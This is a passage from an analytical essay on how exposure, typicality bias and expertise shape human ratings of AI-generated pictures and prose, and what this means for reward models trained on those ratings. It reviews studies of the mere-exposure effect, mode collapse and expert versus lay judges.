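
Accounts of the Millais result also differ. In the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, says people liked the Millais paintings more after exposure. Both accounts could be right if ratings rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. Showing that exposure affected the two painters' ratings differently requires comparing the two changes directly. A significant fall for one painter and a non-significant change for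 the other isn't enough.

The researchers considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as bad art in follow-up experiments, but dropped them after coming to like them, reasoning that bad paintings should have become less appealing. This raises a more basic problem, because if researchers exclude bad paintings that grow more appealing with exposure, their experiments can only confirm that bad paintings don't. The problem doesn't affect the Kinkade result, but it would undermine any replication that chose its pictures the same way.

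Cutting considers the Millais result roughly similar to his own. If the ratings really rose, the experiment partly replicates his lecture study. But Curmei and colleagues describe another experiment in which people's enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale over three 15-second viewings. Long viewings close together may cause boredom that brief ones spread over a term do not.

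Seeing a painting repeatedly can therefore make people like it more or like it less. The claim that the direction depends on the painting's merit rests on a single comparison between two painters.

### From familiar pictures to familiar styles

Cutting's students came to like particular paintings they had seen before. A generator rarely makes the same picture twice, so raters are more likely to know its style than the exact picture. The mere-exposure effect will matter much more for generated work if seeing some pictures in a style also makes people like new pictures in that style.

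The philosopher Bence Nanay points out in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism* that the experiments with art don't test whether seeing some works makes people like similar works they haven't seen. Cutting asked people about the same paintings he had shown them, and so did Meskin and colleagues. Their results can't establish whether seeing many landscapes by Alfred Sisley would make someone like a Sisley they had never seen.

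Research on simpler material suggests that liking can spread from familiar items to similar new ones. In his reply to Nanay, Cutting cites an experiment with Chinese characters and polygons. Repetition raised liking most for the items people had seen, but also slightly for new items of the same kind. Nanay cites a study in which people who had seen several faces came to like a composite of them. Something similar plausibly happens with the smooth, dramatically lit look of many AI images, but a style of painting is much less uniform than a set of polygons.

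One of Cutting's results suggests that people don't simply prefer the most typical example of a style. He asked 21 students to rate how well each picture represented Impressionist painting. Their ratings were not significantly related to the other groups' preferences or to how often the pictures appeared in books. But all the pictures came from one movement, so the result is weak evidence about how people choose between a familiar style and an unfamiliar one.

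Mannering and colleagues' study of faces comes closer to the conditions under which people rate AI images, because participants believed AI had made every face. The faces they rated as more familiar had no significant advantage, and the wording of the instruction did not significantly change this.

This null result is weaker evidence against mere exposure than it may seem. If exposure can raise liking without recognition, asking people how familiar a face feels may miss the effect. Consistent with this, Cutting found no reliable relationship between how often students recognised pictures and which ones they preferred. The face study was also small, so it could easily have missed a slight effect.

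Familiarity may matter for writing too. Readers who liked the regular, rhyming ChatGPT poems in Porter and Machery's experiments may have been responding partly to a form they knew. The effect of familiarity is hard to separate from that of easy language, because familiar forms are usually easier to read. A later section covers typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to favour text to which a language model assigns high probability, and how training can amplify it.

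Labels have a separate effect. People gave poems lower ratings when they believed an AI had written them. This effect should matter less when raters compare two AI images, as they do in Pick-a-Pic, because a label that lowers both scores equally leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. The label matters more when AI work is compared with labelled human work. It could still change choices between two AI images if it makes raters look harder for certain faults, such as malformed hands.

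Cutting, Meskin and colleagues, and Sguerra and colleagues all tested work by human artists and musicians, so their studies give no direct evidence about repeated contact with AI work. People could come to like a generator's usual style as they see more of it, or they could tire of it. If the usual curve applies, they may like it more at first and then tire of it. Ratings from a single session can't show where on that curve the raters are.

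### When generators supply the exposure

Popular generators could influence their own future ratings. A developer trains a generator on people's choices, and its pictures spread through advertisements, websites and social media. People get used to those pictures, then make the choices that train the next generator.

Curmei and colleagues model the effect of exposure on a person's taste. In a simplified version with one feature, suppose π is the level of that feature a person likes best and v is its level in the next picture they see. After seeing the picture, their favourite level becomes

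π_new = π + γ(v − π)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each exposure moves the person towards what they have just seen. If γ is 0.01, each picture moves them 1% of the way from where they are to that picture.

Familiarity could change the verdict on the generator in the earlier colour example, which overshot people's favourite saturation of 1.2 and reached 1.68. Only 28% of people preferred its average picture to the original at 1.0. If everyone then saw 100 pictures at 1.68, with γ at 0.01, their favourite level would rise from 1.2 to about 1.50, and 75% would prefer the generator's picture to the original.

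The reward had predicted 88%. A developer who collected new votes at this point would conclude that the reward had been roughly right all along, even though it was badly wrong when the developer trained the generator.

Nobody knows the true value of γ for pictures, and Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their model would fit real data well. The model also leaves out boredom, so taste always moves towards whatever people see. If people tired of vivid colour instead, their next votes would favour muted pictures, and the loop would correct itself or swing too far the other way. Curmei and colleagues also model hedonic adaptation, in which enjoyment returns to a person's usual level after a while, so the effect of exposure would fade.

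Attention probably matters as well. Nanay cites research in which exposure to things people ignored had no effect on how much they liked them. Pictures that people scroll past may therefore change their taste much less than one would expect from the number of pictures.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse generative models that train repeatedly on a mixture of real data and model outputs, including outputs that people have selected. They cite earlier work showing that a single model trained on its own selected outputs can gradually move towards whatever the people selecting them reward most highly on average. A style could therefore become dominant even if people share only a slight preference for it.

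The result can be different when two models train on each other's outputs, which may include outputs selected by people with different tastes. Zhang and colleagues show that increasing the share of human-selected data for one model can then make that model match its own users' preferences less well in the long run. They also prove that, under certain conditions, both models settle into a stable state if enough of their training data is real, though this doesn't guarantee that people will like the result.

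Each model covers a different half of the loop. Curmei and colleagues let people's tastes change but keep the available content fixed, while Zhang and colleagues let the generators change but keep people's preferences and the real data fixed. In practice, all of these may change together, because viewers get used to AI pictures and human artists see them too.

Mannering and colleagues provide some evidence about the first step, in which rewards change what people see around them. They trained two face generators on different rewards, and the estimated attractiveness of the faces rose during training. The estimates also became less varied, partly because many were approaching the top of the scale. Seeing enough of these faces might make people prefer them more strongly, but the study didn't test that.

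### Is a preference caused by exposure still taste?

One could argue that liking caused by exposure isn't taste. How often publishers have printed a painting is not a feature of the painting, and neither is its position on the left or right of a screen. If Cutting could reverse people's preference between two paintings with a few brief exposures, their original preference may also have been weak evidence about the paintings.

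The effect of exposure is harder to detect than a preference for the left-hand picture. A developer can test for that preference by swapping the two pictures, but can't undo the effect of pictures the raters had already seen. The learned reward's inputs don't include that history, so it may score whatever was common in the raters' surroundings as if everyone found it attractive.

The reply is that all taste comes partly from exposure. Nanay gives the example of film critics who saw many films by directors such as Antonioni and Bergman while training in the 1960s. Many now admire films by Béla Tarr and Abbas Kiarostami, which have similar compositions. If exposure made a preference unreal, the critics' preferences would be no more real than those of people who grew up watching sitcoms.

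Nanay uses this idea to question a common argument for objective value in art. People broadly agree that Mozart is better than Barry Manilow, and some philosophers think the best explanation is that Mozart really is better. Nanay replies that people might agree because they have heard similar music. This doesn't show that Mozart isn't better, and Nanay doesn't claim that it does. The reply assumes that liking spreads from particular works to whole styles, which the experiments with paintings haven't established.

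Cutting takes a middle position. He lists mere exposure as one of six causes that help a painting become and remain famous. The others include early purchase by a collector, entry into a museum and sustained publicity from art historians. He left quality out of his account because he didn't know how to measure it, and says he neither affirms nor denies that it exists.

The reply is right that a history of exposure can't make a preference unreal, because by that standard nobody's preferences would be real. But exposure can change taste in different ways. Someone who looks at a painting repeatedly may notice an awkward figure and like the painting less, or notice a subtle use of light and like it more. There is little reason to discount these changes, because they come from learning about the painting.

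A few two-second glances may instead raise liking without helping the viewer notice anything. Cutting's lecture slides probably worked more like this. The students really did like the pictures they chose, but the change in their choices is no evidence that the pictures were better. A later section discusses whether they would stand by those choices after learning the cause.

A developer should also care where the exposure came from. If raters like orange skies because they grew up with postcards of sunsets, their votes show that a generator that makes orange skies is giving them something they already wanted. If they instead came to like orange skies by seeing that generator's pictures for a year, they may like them just as much, but their votes partly measure how widely those pictures have spread. The developer can't treat those votes as independent evidence that the generator was right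 to make the skies orange.

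## How does a slight preference for typical text make a model's output uniform?

A language model trained on people's preferences often gives nearly the same answer to repeated requests. In one test, five requests for a joke about cars all produced the same joke. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model produces only a few kinds of output even though many would be acceptable.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this example and argues that the problem comes partly from raters' typicality bias, a tendency to favour text to which a language model assigns high probability, other merits being equal. Mere exposure and processing fluency could both produce this bias. It may barely affect any single comparison, but training can turn it into a large effect on what the model writes.

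### From a small bias to a single joke

Zhang and colleagues write the reward as a sum of three terms:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the request and y is an answer. The first term, r_true, is how well the answer serves the request, leaving typicality aside. In the second term, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives this answer. The base model has only learned to predict text, so its probabilities indicate how typical an answer is. α sets how strongly raters reward typicality, and ε is noise that depends only on the request.

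As in the earlier colour example, the best a model can do under a drift penalty of strength β is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Putting the three-part reward into this formula splits the exponential into three factors. The noise factor is the same for every answer to a request, so rescaling removes it. The typicality factor, exp(α · log π_ref / β), is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already there gives

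π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1, and equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the lead of the answers that were already most probable.

Suppose that a model knows three equally good jokes. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, γ is 3, so training cubes each probability and rescales:

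| Joke | Base probability | Cubed | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.885 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.111 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

Raters in this example only slightly favour joke A. Its typicality puts it about 0.14 points ahead of joke B, so under the Bradley–Terry model they choose it 53% of the time. The base model tells A twice as often as B, but the trained model tells it eight times as often. Training raises the chance that five requests all produce the same joke from 8% to 54%.

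The result would be the same if joke A were slightly funnier and raters had no bias, because the model responds only to the total score. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points, which wins 55% of comparisons, multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about seven. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the uniformity to the training objective. A model that maximises its average score with no penalty for drift does best by always giving the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

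### What does the estimate of α measure?

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that were rated equally correct, then checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another, GLM 4.5. With α at 0.57, an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other is rated more helpful about 59% of the time. The estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49 when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and corrected for differences in correctness.

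In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one under five base models in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because these comparisons don't hold quality constant, and better answers may simply be more probable. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets, so that dataset can't show a bias in people.

The HelpSteer test holds correctness constant, but two correct answers can still differ in quality. One explanation of how to remove a wine stain may be clear and well ordered, while another rambles. If the base model also assigns the clear one a higher probability, α will partly reflect raters' preference for clear writing.

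The formula also assumes that typicality isn't part of taste, so enjoying a joke for its familiar form counts as a bias. HelpSteer can't support that assumption, because it uses correctness as a proxy for true usefulness, and a joke or a poem has no correct answer.

The test also departs from the theory by using the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) instead of the probability of the whole answer. Every extra token makes the whole answer less probable, but it doesn't necessarily lower the average. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, a study of AI-written stories (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), each token lowered the log-probability of a base model's story by about 2 on average. If raters responded to whole-answer probability with α at 0.2, a story ten tokens longer would lose 4 points, and they would choose the shorter one 98% of the time. Nobody finds a preference that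 strong, so the per-token average is the more believable measure of what raters respond to.

With the per-token average and answers of equal length, the theory's α is the measured α divided by the number of tokens. For three jokes of 20 tokens each, α falls from 0.57 to about 0.03, and joke A's share rises from 60% to only 66%, rather than 89%.

The effect can still be large when answers differ more in style. Two HelpSteer answers one standard deviation apart differ by about 0.6 per token. With β at 0.1, the typicality term multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by more than 30, whatever their length. The estimate therefore supports a strong general pull towards predictable wording, but it does much less to explain why a model's output narrows to one of several jokes that were about equally likely under the base model.

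Length may also inflate the estimate. The opening words of a text are the hardest to predict, so short answers can look less typical per token because they are short. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that the one-word story "Silence", scored without its prompt, was about three times as surprising per token as an average story. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes length as a systematic influence on people's preferences between answers. If raters like longer answers and longer answers look more typical, part of α reflects a preference for length, and the HelpSteer regression has no term to control for length.

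### Variety lost before anyone votes

A model loses much of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers, before it trains on raters' preferences. In their own measurements, Zhang and colleagues scored how much a model's poems differed in meaning, with 0% for identical poems. The base model scored 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the preference data. If raters' bias were the main cause, most of the loss should have come during preference training.

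Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of an open model, Olmo 3, through the same stages with different training data. They averaged the change in variety over 15 tasks, as a share of the base model's variety:

| Version | Imitating examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
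| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think version learned from the answers of only two other AI models, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this narrow source explains its early loss of variety. Versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. Typicality bias could still have contributed indirectly, since raters' preferences may already have reduced the variety of the models that wrote the answers.

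Training doesn't always reduce the variety of a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models produce output more varied than the human data they should match.

Models' fiction shows this uniformity. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four small current models from different developers for 20,000 stories, using prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. Half of the stories mention a lighthouse, and a quarter have a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as common in these stories as in contemporary novels.

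This is hard to explain with a simple typicality account, because sharpening can only amplify what the base model already favours, and these words are rare in the text that base models learn from. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because a word can be rare overall and still be the most likely choice at one point in a story. A more direct test would be to count the names in stories that a base model writes for the same prompts.

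Hamilton and Mimno looked for another source in the later training data of Olmo 3. Only about 4% of its 78,958 stories contain any of the 11 words, with 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. For the preference data they counted only the winning stories, so we can't tell from these figures whether lighthouse stories were preferred over the alternatives. They speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, and that this leaves the gentle tale of a lighthouse keeper.

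The stock names also differ between companies' models. According to *The Ghost Couple* (2026), Gemini models overwhelmingly use the name Aris Thorne, while GPT models favour Elara Voss. A taste for the familiar shared by all raters wouldn't predict a different name for each company. Differences in training data could explain it, and *The Ghost Couple* suggests the fiction used in fine-tuning as one possible source.

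### Liking a story and getting it every time

A model that always produces the same thing can fail its users even if raters' liking for typical text is a real taste rather than a bias. For example, a reader may like a joke about a flat tyre better than any other joke about cars and still not want to read it five times.

Learned rewards miss the value of variety because they score one answer at a time. Suppose a reader would give joke A a score of 1.0 and joke B a score of 0.9. Reading both is worth 1.9, while reading A twice may be worth little more than 1.0, because the joke is less funny the second time. A reward that adds up separate scores gives two copies of A a total of 2.0, and so ranks them above one copy of each joke. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because raters compare two answers to one request and never see what the model would say next time.

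The reader bothered by the repetition may also not be the one who voted. A thousand people who each receive one story about a lighthouse may all be pleased, but the sameness matters to a teacher marking thirty of these stories or an editor reading submissions. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI help improved individual stories but made them more alike.

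Karouzos and colleagues found a similar split when they had each model write 16 stories for every prompt in a collection. An AI judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A test of single stories can therefore give a near-perfect result while most of the variety disappears. These findings don't show that better stories have to be more alike, because the judge was an AI and base models often write badly.

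*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) used prompts from the same kind of source, a Reddit forum where people write stories on request. Stories by models were consistently more alike than stories by people, and stories by the same model were especially similar.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that most creative tasks reward variety, but some personalised uses favour some sameness. A child, for example, may want the same bedtime story every night. To find out how much variety people want, a developer would have to ask them about sets of answers, but the usual method only asks them to compare two individual answers.

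### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers and a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. A collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but the typical response to this request contains five different jokes.

The probabilities can also be fairly realistic. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text. Direct requests kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a starker case of the same gap, in which more than 94% of calls returned the same option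 when all options should have been equally likely.

On an automatic measure of differences in meaning, verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. Zhang and colleagues also asked people how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
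|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for a list produces nearly all of the gain. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories, though each figure comes from only 30 pairs.

The method sometimes lowers quality. For poems, the basic version lowered GPT-4.1's quality score from 68.6 to 63.7 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 48.7 to 41.5. More elaborate versions, which ask the model to reason first or spread the request over several turns, often avoided the drop in stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave these scores, including those for its own poems, which rose from 60.6 to 69.7. People rated only how different the outputs were, so the study doesn't show whether they would prefer the more varied set. Producing several answers also takes longer and costs more than producing one.

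Verbalized sampling also keeps no record of earlier requests, so a model can offer five varied names today and the same five tomorrow. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested ways of preventing this with 20 models and 44,782 stories. Banning the overused names moved the repetition to new names, many of them invented. Having the model write the story with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities, worked much better and cut repetition by 89% on average. Adding a running count of names already used, and penalising the common ones, brought the reduction to 95%. The chance that two characters picked at random shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%.

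## How far do experts and lay judges disagree about AI-made work?

People trained in creative writing and general readers disagree sharply about the prose that language models produce by default. They disagree much less when the model has been trained on books by the author it is imitating. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which both groups judged the same texts, unlike the lay readers and critics in Marco and colleagues' datasets.

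### Imitations of fifty authors

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual graduate training for literary writers in the United States. The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. For each task, a writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage. The writer then wrote a new version of that passage in up to 450 words, with no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human-written excerpts.

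Three commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each imitated all 50 authors using the same instructions. In a second condition, the researchers finetuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage to be imitated. Each finetuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations of the same author.

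The 28 writers were also the expert judges, but none judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from Britain and the United States, recruited online. Judges saw unlabeled pairs of excerpts with the same content, one written by a human and one by an AI. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt, and in another the one closer in style to the original passage. Three experts or five lay judges considered each pair, and the majority decided the result.

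Experts judged the human excerpt better written in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted. After the models were finetuned, experts judged the AI excerpt better written in 62.2% of pairs.

### What did lay readers prefer?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analyses the same experiment with a larger lay group of 516 people, and counts individual votes instead of majorities. The table shows how often each group chose the AI text. For prompted models, the individual-vote figures are averages over the three models.

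| Task | Experts, majority | Experts, individual | Lay (131), majority | Lay (516), individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 17% | 27% | 56% | 57% |
| Style, prompted | 28% | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Quality, finetuned | 62% | 58% | 69% | 70% |
| Style, finetuned | 81% | 74% | 80% | 80% |

Majority voting makes the experts look more united than they were. Individual experts chose the human text for quality 73% of the time. If three experts vote independently with that probability, the human text wins the majority about 82% of the time, close to the published majority-vote figure of 82.7%. The 73% figure is the relevant one for a developer who trains a reward on individual votes.

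Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing", but in their results section they report a "weaker or no clear preference" for prompted text. The results section describes their data better. Most lay judges chose the AI text for quality in 84 of 150 pairs. If lay judges had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 16% of the time. For style, the majority chose the human text slightly more often than the AI text.

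The larger group hardly changed the estimate for quality but made it much more precise. Lay readers chose the prompted AI text for quality 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, and were almost evenly split on style. The claim that lay readers prefer AI writing is therefore true of prompted models only for quality, and only slightly, while it is true of finetuned models for both quality and style.

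Adding readers also changed the conclusion about finetuned text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the two groups after finetuning, but with 516 lay readers the difference became significant for both quality and style. However, the study still has only 30 finetuned excerpts, and the margins of error don't measure how well the results would carry over to other excerpts.

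Some of the published numbers also make preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 8.16 for the experts' judgements of style after finetuning, and say the odds of choosing the AI excerpt were 8.16 times those of choosing the human one. But experts chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time and the human one 26%, a ratio of about 2.9 to 1. The reported odds ratio is the square of this ratio because the statistical model has a separate row for each text in a pair.

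### How much does each group agree with itself?

An average preference can come from people who share a standard or from people who hardly agree on anything. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree:

| Task | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.41 | 0.08 |
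| Style, prompted | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Quality, finetuned | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, finetuned | 0.54 | 0.26 |

For the quality of prompted text, these figures mean that two experts judging the same pair would agree roughly three quarters of the time, and two lay readers about 55% of the time. Kappa is also roughly the share of the variation in votes that depends on which texts people are comparing. For lay readers that share is about 8%, and the rest comes from differences between readers or from chance.

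Disagreement among lay judges limits what a reward can learn from their votes. If support for the AI text follows a bell curve across pairs, with the average and spread that the lay figures imply, even a reward that captured the exact level of support for every pair would predict only about 63% of individual votes. It could represent the average lay choice accurately, but a developer could learn little from it about what any particular reader would like.

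Low agreement among lay readers may mean that they have consistent but different tastes, or that they are guessing. Kappa is low if one reader always likes long sentences and another always dislikes them, and it is also low if both are guessing. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to judge the same pairs again some weeks later.

Part of the gap between the groups may also come from how carefully each one read. Experts received $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded lay readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two 300-word excerpts at 250 words a minute takes more than two minutes. Everyone had to explain their choices in writing, which makes pure guessing less likely but doesn't guarantee that they read both excerpts in full.

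Experts preferred the finetuned AI text 58% of the time, and their kappa of 0.67 means they must have largely agreed on which pairs the AI won and which the human writer won. If every expert had been slightly more likely to choose the AI text in every pair, kappa would be near zero. Lay readers were closer to that pattern, with a moderate preference for the AI text across most pairs.

The experts and the writers whose work they judged trained in similar American programmes, so the experts may have agreed because they recognised habits their teachers encouraged, rather than good writing. A later section discusses whether expert taste deserves more authority than lay taste.

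### Smoothness and surprise

In explaining their judgments, lay judges often praised an excerpt because it "flows well" or was easier to follow, and called writing moving or beautiful without explaining what made it so. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for them. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for lay judges. They discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and whether an image served the theme, and they often objected when a text explained what the reader could already see.

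This fits the idea that untrained readers prefer easy prose, but the wording of the quality question also encouraged that answer. The instructions for judging quality listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as criteria and defined fluency as natural and smooth writing, so lay judges who chose the smoother text were following them. This may explain some of the lay judges' preference for AI text, since they showed no such preference when asked about style. It can't explain the whole difference between the groups, because the experts saw the same instructions and still gave other reasons.

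Experts sometimes chose the easier text too. After the experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which excerpts AI had written. One writer realised they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had passed over something more original.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at originality by asking 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words, some from fiction in *The New Yorker* and some by language models. The writers marked whether selected phrases in each passage made sense on their own, whether they fitted their context and whether they were original. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

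Experts rarely called a phrase creative for its unusual wording alone. Saakyan and colleagues measured how rare each phrase's word sequences were in the training data of two open models. Rarer phrases were more likely to be rated creative, but about 91% of the ratings for phrases in the rarest quarter did not describe them as creative. One writer found "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative because of what it foreshadowed, although its word sequences were fairly common. A reward that only favoured improbable text would therefore not reproduce expert taste, though one that favours typical text also misses something experts value.

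To compare experts with a wider public, Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 count the original phrases in a passage and the phrases that did not fit their context. They then tested whether these counts predicted people's choices in two sets of 450 comparisons. In one set, experts compared imitations of famous authors by MFA writers and by language models. The other came from LMArena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous language models. A number above 1 means that texts with more of the feature tended to win:

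| Feature, as counted by GPT-5 | Odds ratio, experts | Odds ratio, public |
|---|---|---|
| Original phrases | 1.88 (p = 0.014) | 1.24 (p = 0.054) |
| Phrases that don't fit their context | 0.95 (p = 0.83) | 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

Taken literally, the results show that both groups like originality, but only the public minds when a phrase doesn't fit. That would be odd, since Saakyan and colleagues relied on professional writers to identify such phrases. A more likely explanation is that GPT-5 was bad at finding them. It scored about 41 out of 100 for original phrases and 13.5 for phrases that didn't fit, on a measure that combines the share of marked phrases it found with the share of its choices that were right. The experts may have disliked phrases that didn't fit but that GPT-5 missed, or liked strange ones that it wrongly counted as mistakes.

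The two groups also judged different material, since the experts always chose between a person's text and a model's, while the public chose between texts from two models. A direct comparison of the published coefficients shows no statistically significant difference between the groups for either feature. The result is a reason to run the test with the same texts and human counts, but it is weak evidence that experts and the public value different things.

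Even trained writers may not agree much on which phrases are original. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78, but their version of kappa assumes 50% agreement by chance, so 0.78 means the writers agreed on 89% of phrases. The writers marked only about 7% of phrases as original, and two people who each marked 7% at random would agree on about 87%, mostly because both would leave the same phrases unmarked. Experts can therefore agree on which of two passages is better without agreeing on which phrases make it better.

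### Does training change how people judge pictures?

In Cutting's study of Impressionism, training made little difference to which paintings people preferred. But he compared closely matched pictures, so his results can't show whether training makes people like abstract or complex work more, or bright colour less, which are the preferences one might expect it to affect most.

Untrained people agree much more about generated pictures than about literary prose. HPD v2's untrained raters agreed 78.1% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.56 if chance agreement is 50%, compared with 0.08 for lay readers judging the quality of prompted text. This doesn't prove that taste in pictures is more widely shared, because the raters had detailed instructions and almost everyone has the same reason to reject a picture with a malformed body. If the raters compared two competent paintings in different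 styles, they might agree no more than the readers did.

Developers can also hide differences between trained and untrained viewers when they select raters. HPSv3 required raters to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs of pictures. That test would exclude more than 99% of people who guessed, but also about three quarters of people who agreed with the artists on 70% of such pairs. If the people who pass then agree with the artists about other pictures, that is little evidence of whether the public does.

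### What did finetuning change?

The judges in the main experiment didn't know which texts were by AI, so the experts must have rejected prompted text because of something in the writing rather than its origin. Their judgements also depended on the model. For quality, they chose GPT-4o and Gemini over the human writer only 19% of the time each, but Claude 43% of the time. Claude's result is not statistically different from an even split, even though it was given only a prompt.

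Clichés were probably part of what experts disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the finetuned ones. Among prompted texts, experts were less likely to choose an excerpt the higher Pangram rated the likelihood that AI had written it, but this rating had little bearing on lay readers' choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés account for about 16% of this link for the experts, and that three features of style together account for about 25%, which leaves most of the link unexplained.

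After finetuning, the experts preferred the AI text. This is strong evidence against the claim that experts can always recognise AI prose and will always prefer human prose. It doesn't show that the finetuned models can write a good novel, because the excerpts were short and their content came from a summary. The comparison also slightly favoured the models, because the researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, spelling and awkward constructions in the finetuned excerpts, while at least one of the published human excerpts still contains a spelling mistake.

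The experiment measures the writers' response to the words alone, which are also the only input to a learned reward. The reversal therefore doesn't show that experts would welcome such text if they knew its source. Some of the writers were upset to learn what they had chosen.

GPT-4o took part in both conditions, so its results show most clearly how much finetuning changed each group's verdict. The table shows how often each group judged its text better written than the human one:

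| | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, finetuned | 58% | 70% |

In a Bradley–Terry model, finetuning raised GPT-4o's score relative to the human writers by about 1.7 points among experts and 0.35 among lay readers. The model predicts that, in a direct comparison, experts would choose the finetuned text over the prompted one 85% of the time, and lay readers 59%. These are rough estimates, because nobody has run this comparison and the finetuned texts cover only 30 of the 50 authors.

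Both groups therefore seem to rank the finetuned text first, but experts put the human writers second and the prompted model last, while lay readers reverse those two. A reward trained on lay votes between prompted and human text would learn to favour prompted text, which experts like least. If the data also included finetuned text, lay voters would reward a change that experts want, though only about a fifth as strongly as experts would.

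## Are experts better judges or only different ones?

Experts may disagree with lay judges because they notice more in a work, which gives them some claim to correct those who missed what they saw. Or they may disagree only because they care about different things, in which case they may be just another audience with its own taste.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the best-known case for expert authority in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He thought that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, but also that some people have better taste than others. He says that nobody pays attention to a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal.

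### The key in the wine cask

Hume's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human minds are alike enough that certain qualities naturally please people and others displease them.
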